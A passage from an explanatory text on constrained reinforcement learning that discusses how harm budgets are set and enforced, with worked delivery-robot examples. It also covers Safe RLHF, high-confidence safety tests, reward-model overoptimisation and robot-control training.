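A limit on every answer also rules out some chatbots that a limit on the average would allow, so the best achievable helpfulness either stays the same or falls. RePO's lead over Safe RLHF in helpfulness must therefore come from better training, not from the stricter limit. On Llama, SACPO gained far more helpfulness than RePO but left nearly half of the answers unsafe. A designer could compromise by limiting the average of $\max(\hat C, 0)$ to a small positive number. Very safe answers would still not offset unsafe ones, and the Slater margin would be positive as long as some chatbot was safe on every prompt.

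### Testing the score on new prompts

Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the finished chatbot meets even the limit on its average score. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add the kind of held-out test that Thomas and colleagues proposed. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains the chatbot on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic limit,

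$$\text{mean}(\hat C) + K\,\text{sd}(\hat C) \le \tau,$$

where sd is the standard deviation and $\tau$ is the budget. The margin $K$ grows with the required confidence and shrinks with more data. If the finished chatbot then fails a t-test on the held-out prompts, the method returns "No Solution Found".

In 30 trials with a small model and 1,000 training prompts, HC-RLHF never returned a chatbot that exceeded the budget. This supports the claim that it fails at most 10 per cent of the time, because if the true rate were exactly 10 per cent, 30 trials without a failure would happen only 4 per cent of the time. Every candidate also passed the held-out test, so the experiment shows that the pessimistic training worked but gives little evidence about whether the test would catch a chatbot that exceeded the budget.

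A second experiment tested stricter budgets on Llama 3.2-3B, with only one trial per budget. Both methods met budgets of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's answer more harmless on 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29, with 25 ties. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in 15.

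The guarantee has several gaps. It assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, and Chittepu and colleagues note that people may rephrase requests to avoid detection. It covers an average, so safe answers can offset harmful ones. "No Solution Found" also counts as safe under the theorem, although a developer may respond by deploying the original chatbot, which can be worse than the one that failed the test.

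A more basic problem is that the cost model learns only from comparisons, without Safe RLHF's safe/unsafe labels. Its scores could all be 5 points higher or lower and fit the data equally well, so a budget of zero, or of −12, has no fixed relation to what people consider harmful. Even if the test gives 90 per cent confidence that the average score is below zero, the developer would still need human labels to find out how many answers are harmful.

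### Stopping before a reward model fails

Researchers also use constraints to keep a chatbot from pushing a learned score too far. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a "gold" reward model in place of people and trained a second reward model on its judgements. If a chatbot maximises the second model's score for too long, the gold score can fall. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) use the score at which this decline starts, which they call the "proxy point", as the limit in a constrained problem. The limit marks where the score stops being a useful measure; it doesn't set an acceptable level of harm.

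They tested the idea on GPT-2, a small language model, which had to write the next line of a conversation. One score measured how closely its wording matched a reference reply, and the other whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. The average of several other automatic measures stood in for human ratings. They found the limits as follows:

1. Train the model to maximise one score alone, without a KL penalty, and measure the quality of its replies along the way. Quality first rises and then falls.
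2. Do the same for the other score.
3. Fit a smooth surface that predicts quality from both scores together.
4. Use the pair of scores at the highest point of the surface as the two limits.

The third step is necessary because the two scores are correlated. The best pair of scores differed from the two separate peaks, and limits set at those peaks gave worse results. The final training run keeps the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while holding both scores at their limits. The multipliers can be positive or negative because the scores should be neither too low nor too high.

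This method produced better replies than a fixed weighting of the two scores with the same number of preliminary runs. When the limits were 10 per cent lower, the model improved faster at first, but its quality levelled off sooner. When they were 10 per cent higher, the model pushed the scores past the point where they were useful. Another version searches for the limits during a single, longer run. It tries several pairs of limits, measures the quality at each and moves towards the better ones, though it may settle on a pair that is only locally best.

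All these methods need some access to the true measure of quality, and a developer with that access could instead stop training when quality starts to fall. Moskovitz and colleagues reply that with several scores, each may stop being useful at a different time, so no single stopping point suits them all. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later repeated the approach with a language model as the reward model. It located the proxy point several times and used the most cautious value.

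With a learned cost model, too, lowering the score may stop reducing harm past some point. A chatbot with an average score of −12 may be no less harmful than one with an average of −7. Chittepu and colleagues did not test whether it was less harmful in their experiment with stricter budgets.

### Constrained training for robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models control a robot's movements from camera images and written instructions. They often start from networks trained on large, general collections of images and text, and these networks have no built-in notion of a collision or a broken object. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat the training of such models as a CMDP. They define the safety requirements, provoke many kinds of unsafe behaviour, train the robot under constraints and test the result. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety*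 (2026), each kind of safety cost has its own budget, and the costs come from explicit conditions for unsafe behaviour. The main risk is therefore that the designers forget a condition, rather than that a network misjudges an answer.

Paper Notes' summary reports that *SafeVLA* reduced safety costs by 83.58 per cent and improved task performance by 3.85 per cent on tasks where the robot moves around and handles objects. These are large improvements, but an operator can't tell from a percentage reduction whether the robot met its budgets or how many accidents remain.

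*VLSA* (2025) argues that training alone leaves safety dependent on the network's probabilistic outputs, with nothing to enforce a boundary while the robot is moving. It adds a separate layer that applies explicit safety constraints during operation and needs no training. *ShieldVLA* (2026) instead changes the training. It argues that limits on average cost leave some violations while also making robots too cautious. Its method estimates the region from which the robot can still stay safe, and the robot learns to maximise reward inside that region and to recover near its edge. Across five benchmarks, the paper reports a 57 per cent lower safety cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 0.13 higher.

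ShieldVLA also replaces hand-made cost labels with the output of a model that scores images against a written rubric. New tasks then take less work to label, but the robot may learn to enter any hazard that the scoring model fails to detect, which is the same kind of problem chatbot developers face.

### Is a budget safer when the cost model is wrong?

A budget sets an explicit limit, but whether that makes it safer than a penalty depends on the error in the learned cost function. Suppose a learned model scores the delivery robot's collisions from video. The table compares true collisions per episode under a budget of 0.04 and under a fixed penalty coefficient of 100, which keeps the robot on Slow when the scores are correct.

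| Error in the cost model | Budget of 0.04 | Coefficient of 100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.04 | 0 |
| Reports half the collisions | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Reports twice as many collisions | 0.02 | 0 |
| Scores every trip 0.03 too low | 0.07 | 0 |
| Misses all collisions on Fast | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the model underestimates harm, but its scores are never negative and capture at least a share $k$ of the harm under the robot's final policy, the true expected cost is at most $d/k$. A designer who suspects that the model misses up to half of all collisions can set the budget to 0.02. With a penalty, missing half of all collisions cuts the effective coefficient from 100 to 50, and the robot switches from Slow to Fast. A coefficient above 120 would have prevented the switch, but only by keeping the robot more cautious than the designer wanted.

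The penalty is safer when all scores are too low by the same amount. Subtracting a constant from every trip's score doesn't change which route scores best, so the penalised robot stays on Slow, while the robot with a budget gains that much extra allowance. This is why a cost model trained only on comparisons works for a penalty but not for a budget. Unlike a penalty, Safe RLHF's limit of zero is unaffected by multiplying all scores by the same positive number, because this doesn't change whether their average is above zero. Shifting all the scores can change that.

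Neither method works when the cost model misses a whole class of harm, and a stricter limit can then increase actual harm. Suppose the robot can also use a cycle path, with a reward of 9 and 0.15 collisions per episode, but the cost model doesn't recognise cyclists, so it assigns the path zero cost. With a budget of 0.10, the robot always takes Fast and has 0.10 collisions per episode. With a budget of 0.04, it takes Fast 40 per cent of the time and the cycle path otherwise, which raises the true rate to 0.13. With a budget of zero, or any penalty coefficient above 10, it always takes the cycle path and has 0.15 collisions per episode.

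An adaptive multiplier drops towards zero when the cost model's score falls below the budget, so training concentrates on reward. Dai and colleagues saw this as an advantage in the third round of Safe RLHF, because the chatbot was already safe enough and didn't need to become more cautious. But if the cost model underestimates harm, training stops discouraging it too early, whereas a fixed penalty would still discourage it.

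The clearest advantage of a budget is that it still limits expected harm when the reward model is wrong, provided the cost model is correct. A penalty works as intended only if both models get the trade-off right. If the reward model gives Fast 20 instead of 10, a coefficient of 100 no longer deters the robot, because Fast scores $20 - 10 = 10$ and Slow scores 4. The robot with a budget still takes Fast 40 per cent of the time.

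To measure the cost model's error, the designer can ask people to label a random sample of the finished chatbot's answers and apply the earlier tests to those labels. This is practical for common harms. But to confirm that a harm occurs at most once in 100,000 answers, people would have to label about 300,000 answers without finding one case, and repeat this after every retraining.

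## Choosing the cost budget

Someone has to decide how much harm is tolerable before a CMDP can limit a chatbot to one dangerous answer in 100,000, or a robot to 0.04 collisions per trip, because the theory doesn't supply that number. Setting a budget means claiming that this much expected harm is acceptable in return for what the system does, so whoever sets it should be able to defend it to the people who may get hurt. The figure of 0.04 makes the delivery example easy to calculate, but it would be hard to defend because it allows an average of 400 collisions in 10,000 trips.

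A designer can arrive at a more defensible number as follows:

1. Define the cost so that its expected total has a plain meaning, such as collisions per trip.
2. Find out how much harm is tolerable over the whole period of use, and divide it by the number of episodes.
3. Check that the training software adds up costs in the same way as the budget.
4. Estimate the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve.
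5. Subtract a margin for errors.
6. Calculate how much reward the budget gives up, and how much slightly different budgets would give up.
7. If the budget turns out to be unattainable, ask whoever chose the tolerable total to decide again.

### Costs that read as frequencies

With an arbitrary cost function, nobody can tell whether a budget of 25 is strict or lax. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) mentions earlier researchers who first had to train an agent without constraints to see what costs were typical. A budget chosen this way depends on how badly the unconstrained agent behaves, so a budget set at half that agent's collision rate may still allow far too many collisions.

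Roy and colleagues avoid this by using only indicator costs, which are 1 in any step where a given behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. If an episode has $T$ steps, the budget $d$ then corresponds to a frequency

$$\tilde d = \frac{d}{Z}, \qquad Z = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}.$$

Without discounting, $Z = T$ and $\tilde d$ is the permitted share of steps. The designer can set a limit such as "in lava at most 1 per cent of the time" without any trial runs. To require a behaviour instead of forbidding it, the designer swaps the zeros and ones in the cost. For example, an agent that must look at a marker at least 90 per cent of the time gets a cost of 1 at each step when it looks away, and a limit of 10 per cent.

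The share of steps that violate a limit is a suitable measure for conditions that last, such as speeding, but a poor one for separate accidents, because an agent can lower it by making episodes longer. A robot that has one collision in a 20-step trip has a rate of 5 per cent, and driving around harmlessly for another 80 steps lowers the rate to 1 per cent. For accidents, the designer should count per trip, per delivery or per kilometre, whichever the robot cannot inflate. If accidents differ in severity, separate indicators for scratches and injuries are easier to interpret than one weighted total.

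### From total exposure to a budget per episode

Suppose a company plans 10,000 trips a year and can tolerate 10 collisions a year. The budget is then $10/10{,}000 = 0.001$ collisions per trip. The delivery robot can take Fast on only 1 per cent of its trips, and its expected reward is $4 + 60 \times 0.001 = 4.06$, barely more than it would get by always taking Slow.

This calculation treats 10 as an average. If collisions are independent, the company will have more than 10 in about 42 per cent of years. If the company wants to stay at or below 10 in 95 per cent of years, the expected number has to be about 6.2, which lowers the budget to roughly 0.0006 and the reward to 4.04.

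The budget also depends on how much the company uses the robot. If it expands to 50,000 trips a year and keeps the budget of 0.001, it should expect 50 collisions a year. To keep the total at 10, it would have to reduce the budget to 0.0002. If every robot trip replaces a trip by a human courier, who also hits people occasionally, collisions per trip are a fair basis for comparison. If the robots add new traffic to the pavement, the total matters more.

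### Discounted budgets and plain counts

Many algorithms discount costs, and a budget that ignores this can be wrong by a large factor. Suppose that an episode has 1,000 steps and that the designer tolerates 25 costs of 1 each. If the costs occur evenly throughout the episode, their discounted total with $\gamma = 0.99$ is

$$0.025 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{1000}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 2.5.$$

A cost at step 500 counts for $0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$ times as much as the same cost at the start. The table shows how many evenly spread costs the agent can incur under each combination of budget and estimate.

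| Budget | What the software estimates | Costs allowed per episode |
|---|---|---:|
| 25 (plain count) | Plain count | 25 |
| 25 (plain count) | Discounted total | 250 |
| 2.5 (discounted) | Plain count | 2.5 |
| 2.5 (discounted) | Discounted total | 25 |

In the second row, the logged training cost would be 25, exactly on budget, while the agent did ten times the harm the designer meant to allow. In the third row, the agent would be ten times as cautious as the designer wanted.

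Even the last row is safe only if the costs are spread evenly. An agent could incur no costs until step 367 and then one at every remaining step, for a total of 633 instead of 25, and its discounted total would still be just under 2.5. Dividing by $Z$ corrects the scale of the budget but doesn't prevent the agent from postponing harm.

*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) warns against discounted costs and recommends costs that correspond directly to physical or monetary values. As a compromise, Roy and colleagues compare the budget with a plain average over all steps in the batch, but discount future costs when training the network that predicts them, because this is numerically more stable. The multiplier therefore responds to the real frequency, while the policy learns from slightly wrong predictions.

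How wrong they are depends on the discount factor. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) proves that the difference between discounted and undiscounted state frequencies disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and that the resulting error in the policy's updates shrinks in proportion to $1-\gamma$. For an episode of 1,000 steps, 0.99 is not close enough to 1, since the first 300 steps receive 95 per cent of the total weight. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, the last step receives 90 per cent as much weight as the first.

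Papers do not always make clear which convention they use. Spoor and colleagues define the cost as a discounted sum with a discount factor of 0.99, but some of their limits are 400. If a step can cost at most 1, a discounted sum cannot exceed 100, so those limits make sense only for undiscounted totals.

### How much room does the budget leave?

Before training for reward, the designer can train an agent only to minimise cost. That agent's expected cost estimates the lowest attainable expected cost, and the budget minus this minimum is the Slater margin $\zeta$. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a constraint soft, rather than hard, if its budget is above this minimum. By that definition, most of the budgets in the delivery example are soft, however strictly the company enforces them.

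A very small margin can make learning difficult. For example, the robot might have only two routes, one with no reward and 0.039 collisions, the other with a reward of 6 and 0.04 collisions. With a budget of 0.0395, the best policy takes each route half the time, and the optimal multiplier is $6/0.001 = 6{,}000$. The plain primal-dual method starts on the second route, which exceeds the budget by only 0.0005. With a step size of 100, the multiplier $\lambda$ rises by 0.05 per update and takes 120,000 updates to reach 6,000. With a step size of 1.2 million, it would reach 6,000 in ten updates, but one extra collision in a batch of 100 trips would then move $\lambda$ by 12,000.

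Large multipliers also destabilize the training of neural networks. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) notes that actor-critic methods, which train a policy network alongside a network that predicts its results, are especially sensitive to large values and large swings. It therefore rescales the weights on reward and cost so that they stay bounded. Roy and colleagues similarly make all the weights add up to 1. To test this, they gave an agent an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps, then a feasible one for 2.5 million. Training remained stable with the rescaled multipliers, but with ordinary ones the predictions diverged and performance collapsed.

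Rescaling makes the updates smaller but doesn't create slack. If the cost's weight must be 6,000 times the reward's, the reward's share of the total weight is about 0.00017, so the agent learns very little about its task.

A budget of zero leaves no slack, because costs are never negative. The primal-dual method can therefore raise $\lambda$ but never lower it. For the delivery robot, every $\lambda$ of 60 or more solves the dual problem. Many neural network policies keep a small probability of every action, so the robot will occasionally take Fast, and $\lambda$ will grow for as long as training continues. If even the safest policy has some risk, no policy meets the budget. Even if one did, no finite test could confirm that its risk was exactly zero. A designer who wants no avoidable collisions would do better to remove the dangerous actions or, if the agent can avoid failure with certainty,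 use a large fixed penalty.

### A margin for error

The budget used in training should usually be lower than the one that applies when the agent is in use. For example, when Liu and colleagues accept no violation, they tighten the budget to allow for errors in the estimated costs. Lowering the budget by a small margin $\Delta$ reduces the reward by about $\lambda^*\Delta$, or $60\Delta$ for the delivery robot, and a larger margin can reduce it by more per unit.

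The margin has to cover differences between training runs as well as sampling error. In the tests by Spoor and colleagues, a hopping robot trained with the plain method and a limit of 25 had an average cost of 24.5 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 6.2. If the costs follow a bell curve, nearly half of such runs exceed the limit. To keep 95 per cent of runs within it, the designer would have to aim for an average of about 15, if the spread stayed the same. It may be better to train several agents, test each one on new episodes at the stricter confidence level that repeated testing requires, and discard those that fail.

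A third reason for a margin is that the real environment may differ from the simulator. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, Sun, He and colleagues (2024) propose an algorithm that seeks a policy that meets the constraint even when the model is wrong, with guarantees on the worst-case violation at each update. A cruder remedy is to divide the budget by a safety factor. If the real streets may be 50 per cent more dangerous than the simulated ones, dividing by 1.5 reduces a budget of 0.04 to 0.027 for training, and the robot's expected reward falls from 6.4 to 5.6.

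Margins should be explicit, because several people may each add one without knowing about the others' margins. If a regulator, a safety team and an engineer each halve a budget of 0.04, the robot trains with a budget of 0.005 and earns 4.3.

### Reading the trade-off curve

The designer can also plot the best reward against the budget. For the delivery robot, the slope of this curve is $\lambda^*$:

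| Budget | Collisions per 10,000 trips | Share of Fast | Reward | $\lambda^*$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | 10 | 1% | 4.06 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10% | 4.6 | 60 |
| 0.04 | 400 | 40% | 6.4 | 60 |
| 0.20 | 1,000 | 100% | 10 | 0 |

The curve is a straight line for budgets up to 0.10, so its shape gives no reason to stop at 0.001 or 0.04. The company can use the curve to see what it would give up at each budget, but not to decide how many collisions are tolerable. It should therefore settle on a tolerable total before looking at the curve, or it may be tempted to choose whatever number makes the robot profitable.

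Curves for other tasks bend, which can be a good reason to tighten a budget. Spoor and colleagues plotted reward against cost for eight simulated tasks. In one, where a robot drives in a circle, the curve is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it. A designer with a budget well above 20 could lower it to about 20 and lose little reward. In a task where the robot presses buttons, the slope is about the same everywhere. For the hopping robot, the curve is steep up to about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

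The hopping robot's curve can't be the true optimum if policies may randomise, because mixing a policy from below the flat part with one from above it would earn more reward than the flat part shows. The shortfall must come from imperfect training or from the way Spoor and colleagues smoothed the data, so a measured curve doesn't always show what is achievable. Because they rescaled the gradients, their multipliers don't give the reward gained per unit of extra budget, and a reader has to take that from the slope of the curve.

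For each task, they recommend two or three limits, such as 20 and 150 for the circle task, to cover both steep and flat regions. These limits are sensible for comparing algorithms, but they aren't estimates of how much harm is tolerable.

### One policy for many budgets

A robot may need a stricter budget outside a school than on an empty road, but training a separate policy for every budget takes a lot of computing time. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents CCPO, a method that trains one network to take the budget as an input. CCPO first learns to predict reward and cost for any budget, using the experience of agents trained with only a few different budgets. It then uses these predictions to calculate good action probabilities for many other budgets and trains the network to imitate them.

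Experience was collected with budgets of 20, 40 and 60, and the policy was tested on budgets from 10 to 70 in steps of 5. The table shows the average excess over the budget for this policy and two simpler methods. One gives the budget to an ordinary constrained algorithm as an extra input, and the other blends the two policies with the closest budgets.

| Task | CCPO | Budget as extra input | Blend of two policies |
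|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ball, circle | 0.59 | 5.32 | 4.50 |
| Car, circle | 1.60 | 12.18 | 7.84 |
| Drone, circle | 0.32 | 13.24 | 6.55 |
| Drone, run | 0.23 | 8.66 | 47.97 |
| Ant, run | 3.13 | 8.47 | 0.22 |

CCPO had the lowest excess on every task except the last, where blending was much safer and earned only about 5 per cent less reward. The averages also don't show at which budgets the violations occurred, which matters because an excess of 3 is serious with a budget of 10 and minor with a budget of 70. Yao and colleagues prove a bound on the excess for budgets the agent has not trained with, but it assumes that the predictions are approximately a polynomial function of the budget. They also acknowledge that CCPO needs more computation than primal-dual methods.

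For a budget between two trained budgets, a simpler option is to pick one of the two policies at random for each episode. A conditioned policy is more useful when the budget has to change at short notice or lies outside the range of trained budgets. But it also lets an operator change the budget in a second, so the company should record who changes it and when.

### Tightening the budget gradually

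A strict budget can prevent an agent from ever discovering a good policy that satisfies it. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2024), in *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate this with a grid in which the agent has to cross a cold river to reach its goal. The shortest crossing takes five steps in the water, and the limit is also five. Two standard algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, both learned to stay at the starting point. When Shperberg and colleagues began with a looser limit and tightened it during training, both algorithms found the crossing. The linear version of their schedule uses the limit

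$$d(p) = (1-p)\,d_{\text{start}} + p\,d_{\text{final}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of training completed.

Starting with a looser budget permits more violations during training. If the delivery robot's budget falls linearly from 0.10 to 0.04 over 1,000 episodes, the schedule permits about 70 collisions, compared with 40 under a fixed budget of 0.04. This is acceptable in a simulator, and the method is meant for situations where violations during training do no harm. The schedule also reaches the final limit only in the last episode, so it would be prudent to keep training at that limit for a while. Shperberg and colleagues mention that loosening may even be harmful when the agent is allowed at most one step in the river. An agent could then learn a quick route through the water and later have to abandon it.

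### Budgets that give way

Another approach lets the algorithm exceed the budget permanently, for a price. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for problems where nobody knows in advance whether the budgets are feasible. They adapted it from *Resilient Constrained Learning*, which relaxes requirements in supervised learning by weighing the gain in performance against a cost set by the user. In the simplest case, the designer states a budget $d$ and a charge $h(x)$ for exceeding it by $x$. The algorithm then chooses the policy and the relaxation together:

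$$\max_{\pi,\;x \ge 0}\ J_r(\pi) - h(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d + x.$$

The relaxation $x$ stops where a further small increase would raise the reward and the deduction $h(x)$ at the same rate, $\lambda^*$. If $h(x) = 1000x^2$, the deduction rises at a rate of $2000x$, which reaches $\lambda^* = 60$ at $x = 0.03$. The delivery robot's budget therefore grows from 0.04 to 0.07, and its reward rises to 8.2 before the deduction.

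On icy roads, where even Slow has 0.05 collisions, the same charge again leads to a budget of 0.07. The robot then has a usable policy even though the original problem has no solution. But this budget is looser than necessary, since 0.05 would make the problem feasible.

The form of the charge affects whether the algorithm keeps to the budget. A quadratic charge is almost zero for the first small excess, so the algorithm exceeds any budget that limits the reward at all. If the charge instead starts at a rate of 100 per collision, the robot keeps to the budget of 0.04, because the excess earns only 60 per collision. But if the reward for Fast rises from 10 to 20, the excess earns 160 per collision and the robot goes over budget again, whereas an ordinary budget would still hold. Relaxable budgets are therefore better suited to preferences, or to finding out during development which requirements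 conflict, than to a limit that protects people.

### Several budgets and who should set them

Two budgets can each be feasible alone but impossible to meet together. Suppose the delivery robot is late on 30 per cent of trips on Slow, 20 per cent on Middle and none on Fast. It can meet a limit of 10 per cent on late trips by taking Fast more often. But within a budget of 0.04 collisions, the lowest share of late trips it can achieve is 18 per cent, with the 40/60 mixture. The designer therefore has to check that all the budgets can be met together.

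Many budgets can also make a feasible problem hard to learn. Roy and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal under five behavioural constraints. It could learn the task with any one of them, but with all five it satisfied the constraints and never learned to reach the goal. When they also required it to reach the goal in 99 per cent of episodes, it learned to do so while satisfying the other five constraints. Since adding a requirement can't make new policies feasible, the agent trained with only the five constraints must have been stuck on a poor policy.

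Separate budgets also add up, so a company that allows 0.001 incidents per trip for each of ten hazards allows 0.01 in total. Fixing the total first and then dividing it is safer. The division that loses the least reward gives the same multiplier to every hazard that receives a share, because otherwise the company could gain reward by moving some of the allowance to the hazard with the higher multiplier. But this division may be unfair if the hazards affect different people.

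The engineers who train the robot can calculate the lowest attainable cost, the margin and the trade-off curve. But they have no special authority on how many injuries are tolerable, and they may be under pressure to increase the reward. A regulator, or managers who are accountable for the harm and have consulted the people exposed to it, should therefore choose the tolerable total. If that total is unattainable, the engineers should report this rather than relax it themselves.

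### Is a budget any less arbitrary than a penalty?

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a cost limit directly states the desired outcome in the same units as the cost, whereas a penalty coefficient has no meaning on its own. A limit also carries over more easily to a new task or network. For example, a limit of 0.001 collisions per trip can still apply when a robot's routes change, while the coefficient that produces that rate would change. The choice of limit may still seem as arbitrary as the choice of coefficient, because no fact shows that 0.001 collisions per trip is acceptable and 0.0011 is not.

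An experiment by Roy and colleagues supports the practical part of this reply. They wanted an agent to look at a marker 90 per cent of the time, avoid lava 99 per cent of the time and avoid running out of energy 99 per cent of the time. These frequencies were easy to state in advance, but it was harder to choose penalty weights that would achieve them. The researchers tried seven weights for each requirement. Many weights worked for the marker alone, but only 2 of 49 combinations gave a good policy within the limits for the marker and the lava together, and none of 343 did for all three requirements.

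The reply is weaker when the damage has a known price, as with the traffic cones, because a penalty coefficient then has a clear meaning too. If the company makes more trips, it has to change a budget per trip but can keep the same coefficient. The budget can stay the same when the company charges more per delivery, whereas a coefficient measured in units of reward has to change if those units no longer have the same value.

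The objection is stronger for a company with several systems. Suppose it has one robot with a multiplier of 60 and another with a multiplier of 6,000, and both make the same number of trips. If it moves 0.0005 collisions per trip from the first robot's budget to the second's, the first loses 0.03 in reward and the second gains 3, while the expected total of collisions stays the same. Keeping both budgets unchanged is therefore wasteful unless there is a reason to protect the people near each robot separately. With a difference this large, the company should explain why it treats similar collisions so differently, though the multipliers don't prove that either budget is wrong.

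### Signs of a bad budget in training logs

Some bad budgets leave traces in the training log:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ keeps rising and the cost stays above the budget | No policy meets the budget, or the agent has not found one | Train an agent on cost alone |
| $\lambda$ stays at zero | The budget is too loose, or the cost function misses the harm | Count the harm in some episodes by hand |
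| The cost is within budget, but the reward is no better than for doing nothing | The budgets are too strict together, or the agent is stuck | Loosen the budget temporarily in a simulator |
| The logged cost differs from a plain count by a constant factor | The budget and the estimate use different conventions | Recalculate both from the same episodes |
| $\lambda$ swings between extremes | There is little slack, the estimates are noisy or the step size is too large | Estimate the slack, then try larger batches and smaller steps |
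| The average is within budget, but some runs are far above it | The margin is too small | Lower the training budget or test each run |

$\lambda$ can keep rising even when the budget can be met. If an agent trained only to minimize cost meets the budget, the constraint is feasible and the problem lies in the training. If it doesn't, another policy still might, because this agent's training may also have failed.

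There may be no sign in the log that a budget is too generous. With a budget of 0.04, $\lambda$ can settle at 60 and the cost at exactly 0.04, and the log will look perfect even though the robot is on course for 400 collisions a year.
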